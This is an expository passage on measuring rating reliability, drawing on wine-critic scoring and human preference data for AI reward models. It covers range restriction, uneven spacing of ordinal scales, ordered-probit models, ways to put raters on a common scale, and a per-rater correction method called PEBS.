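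The real loss may be larger, because the formula assumes noise is equally large at every level of quality. Hodgson found judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than ones they liked. A competition or website that keeps only good wines would then keep the ones judges score least consistently. If the noise among those wines has a standard deviation 25% larger than in the full set, the correlation in the example falls to 0.47 instead of 0.55.

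A judge's scores can change without losing information, though. UC Davis summarises another study of wine experts that counted judges as reliable if they put the same wines at the top and bottom the second time, with proportional scores, even if the scores themselves had changed. A judge who marks everything three points lower in the afternoon would pass that test but could fail one based on medals. Hodgson's design largely avoids this problem by putting all three samples in one flight.

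### When two answers are nearly as good

In preference training, both responses to a prompt often come from the same model, so they might be as closely matched as two wines that survived the same selection. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that such responses are at least similar in wording and ideas. The study collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8, on a measure where responses paired at random from the whole collection score between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

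Similar texts can differ in quality, as when two solutions to an equation match except for one wrong sign. Jiang and colleagues note that different responses to an open-ended request often get similar average ratings from people.

They also compared people's ratings with the scores of reward models and AI judges, and the correlation fell substantially when they kept only responses of similar quality. They suggest that these models learned mostly from responses that were easier to tell apart. That may be true, but keeping only similar responses is itself range restriction, which would lower the correlation even if a reward model's errors were no larger for similar responses than for dissimilar ones.

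The nearest AI equivalent of Hodgson's experiment is a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two responses to one of their own past queries. The same model wrote both responses, but it had access to personal information about the participant for only one of them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of the 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

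That is what we would expect if close calls are noisier, but a 15-point gap could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. The researchers took the gap seriously enough to test their reward model only on the "much better" comparisons. Even 58.6% is better than guessing, because participants could also answer that the two responses were about the same.

Separate annotators can disagree at least as much. In *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, and two annotators agreed on 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged. This is close to the 60% in the worked example only by coincidence, since nobody has measured ρ or u for these figures. When people had a preference, an automated judge matched it 72.4% of the time, and more often when its scores for the two attempts were further apart. This is better evidence than the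 retest that agreement depends on the size of the gap, although the agreement is between a person and a machine.

Some disagreement about close pairs is about when to call a tie. Six people judged 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and the analysis included five of the six. In 63% of their disagreements, one person declared a tie and another chose a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa is 0 when people agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Their thresholds for calling a tie may have differed more than their opinions of the answers.

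Equally strong models don't always give equally good answers. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between two models' overall ratings barely predicted whether a comparison between them ended in a draw. The request mattered more, with draws 37% more likely for the easiest requests and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. A weak model and a strong one can both name the capital of France, while the same model may solve a hard proof on one attempt and fail on the next. So range restriction depends on how much the answers being compared differ, and it is probably worst for easy requests.

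Not all disagreement is noise, either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. They found conflicting preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, after leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The most common reason was length, as some people wanted more detail than others. Unclear requests were another frequent reason. Outright errors played a part in only 14% and 24% of the disagreements they examined.

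Each of these people may have a firm opinion and might repeat it a week later. Adding more annotators would give a better estimate of the average taste, but it would not reveal a quality on which everyone agrees. The formula treats such differences as noise, which is reasonable only if the developer wants to measure the average taste.

Unlike wine competitions, developers can address this problem by choosing pairs that differ more. For each participant, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* started with 100 candidate pairs and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences linked to personal information. Wider gaps should make the judgements more reliable. But a reward model trained on these pairs may later have to rank many similar responses from a single policy, and good results on the easy pairs would not show that it can.

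Annotators also differ from wine critics in that generous ratings bring them no publicity. Participants in that study earned $14 an hour whichever response they preferred. Visitors to Chatbot Arena learn the models' names only after voting, so they can't easily favour a company. Arena voters became harsher, whereas critics' scores rose gradually under commercial pressure.

Annotators have other incentives, however. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* left out an annotator who had agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. Annotators who expect such filtering have some reason to give the answer they think others will give, much as Goode stays in the range of his peers. That would make their answers look more consistent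 than their opinions are.

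## When uneven spacing makes an average misleading

Adding judges reduces the noise in an average score, but it can't correct a scale whose steps are unequal. Suppose two judges each give wine A 90 points, while wine B gets 84 from one and 95 from the other. A has the higher mean score, 90 against 89.5. If scores of 84, 90 and 95 stand for qualities of 1, 5 and 12 for both judges, A's average quality is 5 and B's is 6.5, so B is better on average despite its lower mean score.

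Slightly uneven spacing can be enough to make the average misleading. One judge gives A 90 and B 84, and the other gives A 90 and B 95, so A has the higher average score. But B is better on average if the five points from 90 to 95 cover more quality than the six from 84 to 90, which happens when a point above 90 is worth more than 1.2 times as much as a point below it. If the first judge had given B only 70, a point above 90 would have to be worth more than four times as much.

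### When no relabelling can change the order

The same reasoning works for any number of scores, because the difference between two means is a sum over thresholds:

mean of A − mean of B = sum of gap × (A's share above − B's share above)

A threshold is any score that either item received, except the highest. Its gap is the distance to the next score up, and an item's share above is the proportion of its scores that exceed the threshold. All of A's scores and half of B's exceed 84, while none of A's and half of B's exceed 90. A's average minus B's is therefore half the lower gap minus half the upper gap, which is 0.5 in points and −1.5 in quality.

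A monotone transformation changes the gaps but not the shares, and every gap stays positive. If A's share is at least as large as B's at every threshold, which statisticians call stochastic dominance, no monotone transformation can put B's mean ahead. If A leads at one threshold and B at another, a transformation that stretches the gap where B leads far enough will put B's mean ahead. The economists Kaiser and Lepinteur prove the equivalent condition for regression results in an earlier version of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*.

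*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example in which 100 Marines and 100 college students say how often they feel sad.

| Share who feel sad more often than... | Marines | Students |
|---|---|---|
| never | 60% | 95% |
| rarely | 45% | 83% |
| sometimes | 40% | 64% |
| often | 30% | 20% |

Scoring the answers from 1 to 5 gives the students a mean of 3.62 and the Marines a mean of 2.75. But more Marines than students say they are always sad, so some relabelling would reverse the two means, though it would have to be extreme. If the other steps were equal, the step from "often" to "always" would need to be more than 9.7 times as large as each of them.

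Schnuerch and colleagues point out that switching to ranks or medians doesn't avoid the problem, because any single summary hides that the two groups differ in opposite directions at different points. They recommend checking for dominance before comparing averages of any kind. The check shows whether a reversal is possible, but how likely it is depends on how uneven people's scales are.

### Cut-points and hidden quality

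The ordered-probit model estimates that unevenness from the ratings themselves. It assumes that raters' impressions of an item follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Cut-points divide the line of latent quality into intervals, one for each score, and a rater reports the interval in which the impression falls. The probability of a score k is

P(score = k) = Φ((τ_k − μ) / σ) − Φ((τ_{k−1} − μ) / σ)

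where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x, and τ_k is the cut-point between scores k and k + 1. The lowest score has no lower limit and the highest has no upper one. Software then searches for the cut-points, means and spreads that make the observed ratings most probable. If the cut-points turn out to be unequally far apart, the scale has uneven spacing.

A histogram of a critic's scores can't show whether a score is common because it covers a wide range of quality or because many wines fall within that range. The ordered-probit model separates the two by assuming that quality follows a bell curve. If 89s are scarcer than the curve predicts, the model assigns them a narrow range of quality. If the true distribution has another shape, the estimated cut-points will be wrong. Checking for dominance requires no such assumption, which is a good reason to do it first.

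In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed every article in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for scales of agreement. All 68 articles that analysed ordinal data treated the answers as ordinary numbers (the count comes from the teaching slides *Ordinal Models*).

Liddell and Kruschke showed that this practice can lead to three kinds of error. In a false alarm, two groups have different average scores even though their latent means are equal. In a miss, the average scores are equal even though the latent means differ. In an inversion, the group with the higher latent mean gets the lower average score.

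All three can occur even when the cut-points are equally spaced. Take a five-point scale with cut-points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and four AI models whose answers vary in quality:

| Model | Mean quality | Standard deviation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| Erratic 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.97 |
| Erratic 2 | 5.0 | 2 | 4.23 |
| Erratic 3 | 5.6 | 2 | 4.48 |

Steady and Erratic 1 are equally good on average, but their scores differ by half a point. Erratic 2 is better than Steady but scores lower. Erratic 3 is better than Steady by more than a full step, yet they have the same score.

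This happens because the top score, 5, covers everything above 4.5, so an erratic model gets no extra credit for its best answers but loses points for its worst ones. Wine critics' 100-point scale is capped in the same way, so a critic who averages scores near the top tends to favour consistent producers over brilliant but unreliable ones.

The errors in the table depend on unequal spreads. If two items have the same spread, the one with the higher latent mean has a larger share above every cut-point, wherever the cut-points lie, so the average scores come out in the right order apart from sampling noise. If the spreads differ, each item can have the larger share above some cut-points. A chart in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* plots average scores against latent mean and spread, and marks pairs of groups that show each of the three errors.

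Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal questions doesn't reduce the problem. If the questions have similar ceilings, they share the same distortion, and averaging removes only errors that differ between questions. Treating the scores as numbers also provides no reliable way to detect the problem. With real star ratings for two films, one film came out higher in a standard test of the averages, while the other came out higher under the ordered-probit model, which fitted the ratings much better.

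### Ratings of computer-generated text

Researchers who compare language models often average people's ratings of the models' text. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) cites a survey of 38 papers that used Likert scales for this purpose. In 31 of them, the researchers assumed equal steps between ratings, and only one paper gave a reason.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that rounding alone can reverse a preference between two systems, even if raters perceive the steps as equal. Suppose raters round up to the next whole number. Two answers of quality 2.1 both score 3, while answers of quality 2 and 3 score 2 and 3. The second pair has the higher average quality, 2.5 against 2.1, but the lower average score, 2.5 against 3. This reversal requires no relabelling, because answers with the same score can differ in quality. It can therefore occur even when one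 system's scores dominate the other's.

On a scale with fixed limits, however, rounding up adds less than one point to any score, so it can reverse the order of two systems only when their average qualities are less than a point apart. Gaps that small are common because new systems are often small improvements on old ones.

They also asked annotators to rate stories written by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and by humans. The researchers expected five preferences, including one for each larger model over the next smaller one. Average ratings on a five-point scale recovered only two of the five and put the human stories significantly below those of the largest model. All five appeared when annotators saw samples from two sources and estimated how likely they were to prefer one source to the other. The second method changed the question as well as the scale, so the experiment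 doesn't show how much of the failure came from uneven spacing.

Treating ordinal ratings as evenly spaced can also hide real differences. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted ordered-probit models to six sets of human ratings of text, then used the results to simulate new experiments. Each experiment compared two systems on 50, 100 or 500 texts each, with 3 or 10 ratings per text. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of a step to a full step. For each combination of these settings, they ran 100 simulations and counted how often a statistical test found the difference.

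An analysis that treated the ratings as ordinal always detected a difference between systems more often than one that treated them as evenly spaced. With 50 texts, the ordinal analysis did about as well as the other did with 100. Its advantage was largest when the systems were close and the ratings varied a lot. Real systems were usually close, with nine of 12 estimated differences smaller than three-quarters of a step. Researchers with 100 texts and three ratings per text needed the ordinal analysis to detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, unless the ratings varied unusually little.

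These simulations somewhat favour the ordinal analysis because Howcroft and Rieser generated the ratings from an ordered-probit model, so the analysis had the right form, which no one can guarantee with real raters. The results are good evidence of what researchers lose if raters do use cut-points, but they concern missed differences and reveal little about how often averages come out in the wrong order.

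### How evenly people use rating scales

It is easier to prove that averages can mislead than to show that they usually do. The Happier Lives Institute and Larroulet Philippi both treat equal spacing as a matter of degree, so a slightly uneven scale may still be good enough for many purposes.

Some comparisons support this defence. In *Development of the SWB-HL*, 173 older adults with hearing loss completed an 18-question questionnaire on well-being. The questions' average scores correlated at 0.92 with the averages from an ordered-probit model, so the two methods ranked the questions in mostly the same order, although questions with similar averages could still be ranked differently.

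We can use people's behaviour to check whether a scale is evenly spaced without relying on a statistical model of the ratings. Kaiser and Oswald found in 2022 that people's satisfaction with their jobs, homes and health predicts how likely they are to leave or change them, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. If a step near the bottom of the scale stood for far more dissatisfaction than a step near the top, we might expect it to have a far larger effect on quitting. However, the effect of dissatisfaction on quitting could also be curved, in a way that cancels out the uneven spacing.

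The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, in which Kaiser and Lepinteur define a measure of unevenness, C. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring points on a scale, divided by the largest standard deviation possible for a scale of the same length. C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale.

In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in the US and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Each person then arranged a set of sliders, one for each point on the scale, to show how far apart the points had seemed. The sliders started in random positions so that nobody could produce an even scale by leaving them alone. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, C averaged 0.17 after corrections for lack of effort and for people who said they had meant the gaps to be equal.

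Kaiser and Lepinteur compared this with three other methods:

| Method | Average C |
|---|---|
| Tell half the respondents to treat the steps as equal, then compare their answers with the other half's | 0.12 |
| Ask people to state the size of each gap | 0.12 |
| Compare people's ratings of their own height with their actual height | 0.14 |
| Compare people's ratings of their own weight with their actual weight | 0.17 and 0.24 in two surveys |

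The third method, which supplied the figures for height and weight, doesn't depend on how well people can describe their own use of a scale, but it assumes that they use a scale for height in much the same way as one for satisfaction.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures from linearity mild, which seems a little generous. The typical C is 0.17, the value a scale from 0 to 10 would have if half its steps were three times as large as the other half. People clearly space the points more evenly than chance would, since sliders left in random positions average about 0.3, and very few people have a C above 0.5.

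The methods also gave different results about which steps are larger. In an earlier version of the paper, the experiment with instructions suggested that points from 0 to 4 cover a slightly wider range of satisfaction than the points above them. The ratings of height suggested that the points from 8 to 10 cover a wider range. This research therefore doesn't give developers a standard correction to apply to their own ratings.

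Wine critics might space their scores less evenly than survey respondents do, because medals, shop displays for wines above 90 and reputations can depend on critics' scores. Nobody appears to have measured C for critics, but they avoid particular scores, which suggests that a value from life-satisfaction surveys would be too low.

### How much unevenness published results can withstand

Kaiser and Lepinteur then calculated how uneven a scale would have to be to reverse published findings. They reproduced 73 papers on well-being from 30 leading economics journals, with 28,522 estimated effects. An effect is the difference in reported well-being associated with something like unemployment, after adjusting for other factors. For each effect, they looked for the spacing with the lowest C that would change its sign, so that something harmful would appear beneficial or the reverse.

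For about 60% of the 28,522 effects, some spacing would reverse the sign. The share falls to 25% if C can be no higher than the average found among respondents, about 0.15 to 0.20. Most of the effects were for control variables, and the original papers never printed them. Among the effects that the papers' conclusions relied on, those significant at the 5% level almost never changed sign at a plausible C.

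By the same calculation, the comparison between Marines and students reverses only if the spacing has a C of about 0.66 or more, far above any average in the surveys. Failing the dominance check is therefore, on its own, a weak reason to distrust a result.

Changing the spacing removed an effect's statistical significance more easily than it reversed the effect's sign. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if there were no real effect. Of the effects with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, about 85% lost their significance under some spacing with a C of 0.15 to 0.20. Of those with p-values below 0.001, 95% stayed below 0.05 under every spacing. An effect's size relative to its margin of error was the strongest predictor of whether its sign was stable.

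Ratios of effects held up worst when the spacing changed. Economists use these ratios to estimate how much extra income would make up for losing a job. In nine of the papers, the effect of unemployment was on average two to five times the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income with plausible spacings, and one to ten times with any spacing allowed.

Even with 1.2 million survey responses from Americans, the estimated income needed to offset unemployment depends on how the steps of the response scale are spaced. If the steps are equal, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year. If they can be uneven, with a C of up to 0.20, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. More data would reduce the margin of error around each of these figures, but it wouldn't narrow the range caused by uncertainty about the spacing.

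Ratings of risk attitudes and trust are even more sensitive to uneven spacing than ratings of well-being. Among results in the five most prestigious economics journals, some spacing could reverse 41% of the effects on well-being, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust. None of these studies asked people to rate the quality of someone else's work, so the exact percentages may not apply to wine or AI answers. But the reason signs are safer than ratios still applies, because it follows from the arithmetic of averages.

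### Signs, sizes and ratios

Suppose the second version of an AI model has an average rating 0.4 points above the first, and the third has an average 0.2 points above the second. If each version has at least as large a share of ratings above every threshold as the one before, changing the spacing between ratings can't change the order of the versions' averages. But the first improvement need not be twice as large as the second. If the largest step on the scale is three times the smallest, the first improvement could be anywhere from two-thirds as large as the second to six times as large.

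The ratio of the two gains depends on where on the scale each one occurred. If the second version turned some 1s into 2s, and the third turned some 4s into 5s, the gains involve different steps, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which was larger. If both versions only turned 4s into 5s, the first gain is twice the second however the scale is spaced, because the size of that step cancels out. This matters for a reward model trained on ratings because training weighs gains from different parts of the scale against each other.

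If a developer publishes only average ratings, readers can't check for dominance or see which steps produced a gain. They need the number of ratings at each point of the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur recommend that researchers also report the lowest C that would change the sign of a result, and the range that any important ratio could take.

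## Putting different raters on one scale

The averages in the last section assumed that a given score meant the same thing to every judge. When it doesn't, whoever spreads their scores most widely has the most influence on the total. Suppose three judges score two wines:

| | Wine A | Wine B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 95 | 80 |
| Judge 2 | 89 | 91 |
| Judge 3 | 89 | 91 |
| Total | 273 | 262 |

A wins by 11 points, although two of the three judges prefer B. Judge 1 scores A 15 points above B, while the other two judges' leads for B add up to four points. *Wine stars and bars*, a paper on combining critics' verdicts, calls this the range effect.

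Converting the scores to ranks removes the effect, and B wins two first places to one. B also has the higher median, 91 against 89. But both methods ignore how strongly judge 1 preferred A. As *Wine stars and bars* acknowledges, a wide range of scores may reflect strong opinions and not just a habit of using more of the scale. Judge 1 may have noticed a fault in B that the others missed.

The judge's other scores help tell the two apart. A 15-point gap is unremarkable from someone who regularly scores wines anywhere from 60 to 98, but harsh from someone who rarely goes below 88. Another drawback of ranks is that they work only if everyone judges the same items, as *Finding the Wise and the Wisdom in a Crowd* (Carayol and Jackson, 2021) points out. Coming second out of three wines is not the same as coming second out of thirty.

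### Matching the centre and spread

A z-score measures how far a score is from the judge's own average, in units of that judge's standard deviation:

z = (score − judge's mean) / judge's standard deviation

If the standard deviation of judge 1's scores is 7.5 points and that of each other judge's scores is 1 point, all three gaps are two standard deviations wide. The two judges who prefer B then outvote judge 1, and B wins. If judge 1's standard deviation is 3 and the others' is 2, judge 1 prefers A by five standard deviations while the others each prefer B by one, so A wins. Z-scores therefore keep some of the strength of a judge's preference, measured against how much that judge's scores usually vary. However, they need a fair number of scores from each judge. With only two wines, the z-scores of a judge who prefers one of them are always 1 and −1, so the method reduces to a vote.

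De Nicoló used z-scores to re-score the Judgment of Paris, the 1976 tasting in which French experts compared Californian and French wines. A Californian wine still came first among the reds, but its lead over the French wine in second place was tiny. When De Nicoló grouped the reds using the smallest statistically significant difference, four shared the top class, three of them French.

Converting scores to z-scores assumes that every judge's opinions have the same centre and spread, so that any difference in the centre or spread of their scores must come from how they use the scale. Benjamin and colleagues object that this confuses scale use with real differences in opinion. If a judge found all the wines similar, standardising would stretch that judge's small differences until they looked as large as everyone else's.

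The assumption is even less safe when judges taste different wines. A critic who visits only famous estates may have a high average because the wines are better, and z-scores would make a typical great wine look average. De Nicoló's 2021 Bordeaux sample has a mild version of this problem. Four of its five critics had similar means and standard deviations, but Jancis Robinson's differed, perhaps partly because she had rated fewer of the wines.

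Z-scores also give a careless judge as much influence as a careful one. Carayol and Jackson first rescale the ratings, then model each one as the item's quality plus the judge's bias plus an error whose typical size varies from judge to judge. They weight each judge by the inverse of the variance of those errors, so a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 counts four times as much as one whose errors have a standard deviation of 4. Estimating quality requires knowing the judges' biases and errors, and vice versa, so they estimate everything together. For the Judgment of Paris, their ranking differs from the one based on the original averages.

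"Accuracy" in this model means agreement with the average score a very large number of tasters would give. If only judge 1 can detect the fault in wine B, the method will treat that skill as error.

### Matching the whole distribution

Cardebat and Paroissien wanted to convert Robinson's scores out of 20 into Robert Parker's scores out of 100. Multiplying by five turns her 16.5 into 82.5, which is far below Parker's average for Bordeaux. An affine rule can instead match the ends of the ranges that the two critics use, roughly 12 to 20 for Robinson and 70 to 100 for Parker:

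y = 3.75x + 25

The affine rule converts 16.5 to about 87. But 16.5 is near the middle of Robinson's scores, while the middle of Parker's is around 90. The rule puts only 8% of Robinson's scores above 90, where more than half of Parker's fall.

Quantile mapping matches the shape of the two critics' score distributions as well as their centre and spread. It finds the share of Robinson's scores at or below a given score, then converts that score to the Parker score with the same share at or below it. In Cardebat and Paroissien's data, 9.2% of Robinson's scores are 15 or lower, so her 15 becomes 86, the Parker score at the same position. Her 16.5 becomes a score near 90.

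Z-scores can also convert one critic's scores into another's, by choosing the Parker score that is as many standard deviations from his mean as Robinson's score is from hers. Using the means and standard deviations of all their Bordeaux scores, the four methods compare as follows:

| Robinson's score | Multiply by 5 | Match the ends | Match mean and spread | Quantile mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
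| 15 | 75 | 81.3 | 85.4 | 86 |
| 16.5 | 82.5 | 86.9 | 90.7 | about 90 |

The last two columns nearly agree, so at these scores the affine rule's main problem is that it relies on each critic's most extreme scores, not that it is a straight line. The correlations between critics also suggest that quantile mapping is close to a straight line. A straight-line conversion can't change a correlation, and quantile mapping changed each critic's average correlation with the others by no more than 0.025.

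The method needs items that both critics have scored, so Cardebat and Paroissien built the conversion only from wines that both Parker and Robinson had rated. If they had used all of each critic's scores, and Robinson had tasted more top wines than Parker, her median wine would have been better than his, and matching their medians would have undervalued the wines she scored.

Even with a common set of wines, quantile mapping removes any difference in how much the two critics liked them overall, along with the difference in scales. If Parker enjoyed Bordeaux more than Robinson did, the converted scores would not show it. Disagreements about particular wines or years remain. After conversion, Robinson's average for the 2013 vintage is 91.1 and Parker's is 88.9, a difference that is hard to see from her original average of 16.3.

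The converted scores also inherit the spacing of the reference critic's scale. If Parker rarely gives an 89, few converted scores will be 89. The method doesn't show that Parker's points are equal steps in quality, and choosing another reference can change which wine wins. Suppose Robinson's 15, 16.5 and 17.5 correspond to Parker's 86, 90 and 95. Both critics place wine A at the middle level, but one places wine B at the lowest and the other at the highest. B wins on Parker's scale, averaging 90.5 to A's 90, but loses on Robinson's, averaging 16.25 to A's 16.5. Cardebat and Paroissien chose Parker because readers knew his scale best, and left open who should replace him after he stopped tasting new Bordeaux in 2015.

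### Asking everyone the same question

Both kinds of conversion infer how a person uses the scale from the same scores they are meant to correct. Benjamin and colleagues avoided this with their calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. Respondents answered 18 of them on a slider from 0 to 100. Nine asked about something visual, such as how dark a circle or how curved a line was. The other nine described a situation, such as how well someone could remember things, and asked respondents to rate that aspect of life.

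They describe each person's use of the scale by two numbers, a shift and a stretch:

report = 60 + shift + stretch × (common value − 60) + error

The common value is what respondents would report on average for the same situation. The shift moves a person's answers up or down, and the stretch spreads them out or squeezes them around 60, a centre the researchers estimated from the data. If a situation has a common value of 80, someone with a shift of 8 and a stretch of 1.3 would report 94, while someone with a shift of −8 and a stretch of 0.7 would report 66. Neither person is unusual, since these shifts and stretches are each only about one standard deviation from the average.

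Kaiser (2026), in *Comments on: Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity*, lists four assumptions behind the method. Any person's scale must be a linear function of any other's. Everyone must perceive the calibration questions in the same way. Each person must use the scale the same way for those questions as for the questions of interest. Errors must be independent.

The second and third assumptions are hard to meet with the same question. People probably agree about how dark a circle is, but they may not rate circles as they rate their lives. With questions about well-being, they are more likely to use the scale as they do for their own lives, but they may imagine the situations differently. In an evaluation in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), Kaiser finds the straight-line assumption convincing but doubts whether one question can meet both of the others.

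The survey shows the same tension. People's average ratings of their own well-being correlated at only 0.12 with their average answers to the visual questions, but at 0.39 with their average answers about the described situations. The described situations may have correlated more strongly because they capture scale use better, or because people filled in missing details from their own lives.

Even 18 questions were too few to correct one person's answers reliably. Undoing a stretch means dividing by it, and the typical standard error of an individual's stretch was 0.27. If someone's true stretch is 0.6 but the estimate is 0.3, the corrected differences between that person's answers will be twice as large as they should be. Benjamin and colleagues therefore corrected averages and correlations for the whole sample instead of individual scores.

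The correction brought subjective ratings closer to facts. People rated their own height from 0 to 100 and also reported it in feet and inches. With both measures standardised, the slope relating the ratings to reported height rose from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

Kaiser points out that correcting for scale use had only modest effects on estimates of what predicts life satisfaction. That would be good news for research on well-being, but the respondents were all American online workers, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Alberto Prati, the other evaluator for The Unjournal, worries that large surveys might have room for only two or three calibration questions, and it's unclear how well the method would work with so few.

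A developer could ask every annotator to score the same few AI answers for calibration. But annotators often disagree about which answer is better, so many answers would have no agreed value. The developer would need to choose answers whose quality is obvious, and annotators might use the scale differently for those than for difficult ones.

### A separate line for each rater

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) proposes a reward-model correction that needs no extra questions. Raj tested it mainly on PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the AI responses in their own conversations from 0 to 100. Each person has a stable identifier, so researchers can tell which ratings came from the same rater.

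Raj first trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a line for each rater:

score = slope × reward + offset + noise

The slope is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward, and the offset shows how generous the rater is. PEBS only predicts what score a particular person would give a response. It does not change the reward model.

A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters, a technique known as shrinkage:

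final estimate = w × rater's own estimate + (1 − w) × average for all raters

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the variance of the error in this rater's own estimate. On PRISM, the offsets have a variance of about 116 and the noise has a variance of about 552. With six ratings, V for the offset is 552/6, or 92, so w is 0.56. A rater who appears 20 points more generous than average then gets an offset only 11 points above average. With 50 ratings, w rises to 0.91 and the offset to about 18 points.

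Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters by predicting ratings that it had not used to fit the lines:

| Method | Typical error, in points | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without a fitted line | 27.13 | 6.3% worse |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | none |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | 7.02% better |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | 8.58% better |

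The improvement is small, about two points on a 100-point scale. Most of it comes from fitting a separate line for each rater. Shrinkage matters more when data are scarce. PEBS beats the common line once it has five ratings per person, while separate lines without shrinkage need 20 to match the common line. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. It pulls estimates for people with few ratings towards the majority, even when their views really are unusual.

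Most of the gain depends little on the reward model. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46%, and this part of the gain remains even when Raj shuffles the rewards so that they no longer match the responses, because it requires only knowing that some people give higher scores than others. Correcting the slope as well adds only about one percentage point, and that part disappears if the rewards are meaningless.

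A rater's high offset may not come from how they use the scale. PRISM participants had different conversations, so some may have received better answers. Some may also have been easier to please. A second dataset, PluriHarms, rules out the first possibility because its 100 annotators gave 15,000 harm ratings to 150 prompts, enough for each annotator to rate every prompt. PEBS reduced the error there by 9.66%. But someone who gives high harm scores may consider more things harmful. PEBS can predict such differences without determining whether they come from the person's use of the scale or from their opinions.

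Demographic groups can't replace a separate line for each rater. Of the six characteristics Raj tested, only gender was clearly related to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Benjamin and colleagues similarly found that demographics explained 7% of the variation in people's shifts and 14% of the variation in their stretches.

A fixed line also assumes that a rater's habits stay the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that they may change during annotation. Raj fitted lines to each person's earlier ratings and tested them on later ones. The improvement was 7.55%, which suggests the habits are fairly stable. It fell to 5.88% when the test ratings came from a conversation the method had not seen. P-GenRM, a rival method that groups users into learned types, achieved 8.13% on that stricter test but needs more computation per use.

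### Where the correction fails

PEBS failed badly with some base models, the language models from which the reward models are built. These tests used HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. When the reward models were trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error for coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. With Mistral-Small, the result was too uncertain to count as a gain or a loss.

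The two models that failed gave nearly the same prediction for many responses, which may partly explain the failures, although Raj does not claim to have established the cause. The failures are also weaker evidence about human raters than they might seem, because the "raters" were really different qualities. PEBS helped with all three reward models that Raj tried on PRISM and PluriHarms, including one built on a smaller Llama.

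Even where PEBS works, it can't improve pair accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model favours the response that the person preferred. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 and 3. A line with a slope of 10 and an offset of 40 turns these into 60 and 70, while one with a slope of 5 and an offset of 60 turns them into 70 and 75. The second response scores higher in both cases, as it would with any positive slope. In Raj's test, pair accuracy was 68.34% both with PEBS and with one line for everyone.

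The size of the gap can change. It was 10 points on the first line and 5 on the second. The offset cancels out because it applies to both responses. So correcting the offset doesn't affect a comparison between two responses judged by the same person, even though it provides most of the improvement in predicting scores.

Raj found that PEBS improved the Bradley–Terry loss by 5.7% on average, though the median improvement was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. This is puzzling because the standard form of the loss depends only on the gaps between rewards, so the offsets cancel and only those raters' slopes could matter.

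Raj also trained a policy with the correction, using a separate, ready-made reward model. With the original rewards, performance collapsed once the policy had drifted a certain distance from its starting point, but it held up with the corrected rewards. This is encouraging, but the corrected slopes change both how much each rater's prompts count and the overall strength of the reward, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. It also covers only one combination of models.

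In another experiment, Raj relabeled the preference pairs with the corrected rewards and trained new policies on the relabeled pairs. Pair accuracy rose by 12.9 percentage points for one model and 8.8 for another. But a linear correction with a positive slope doesn't change which response in a pair has the higher reward, so replacing the human labels with labels from the uncorrected reward model could have produced much of this gain.

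### Uneven spacing remains

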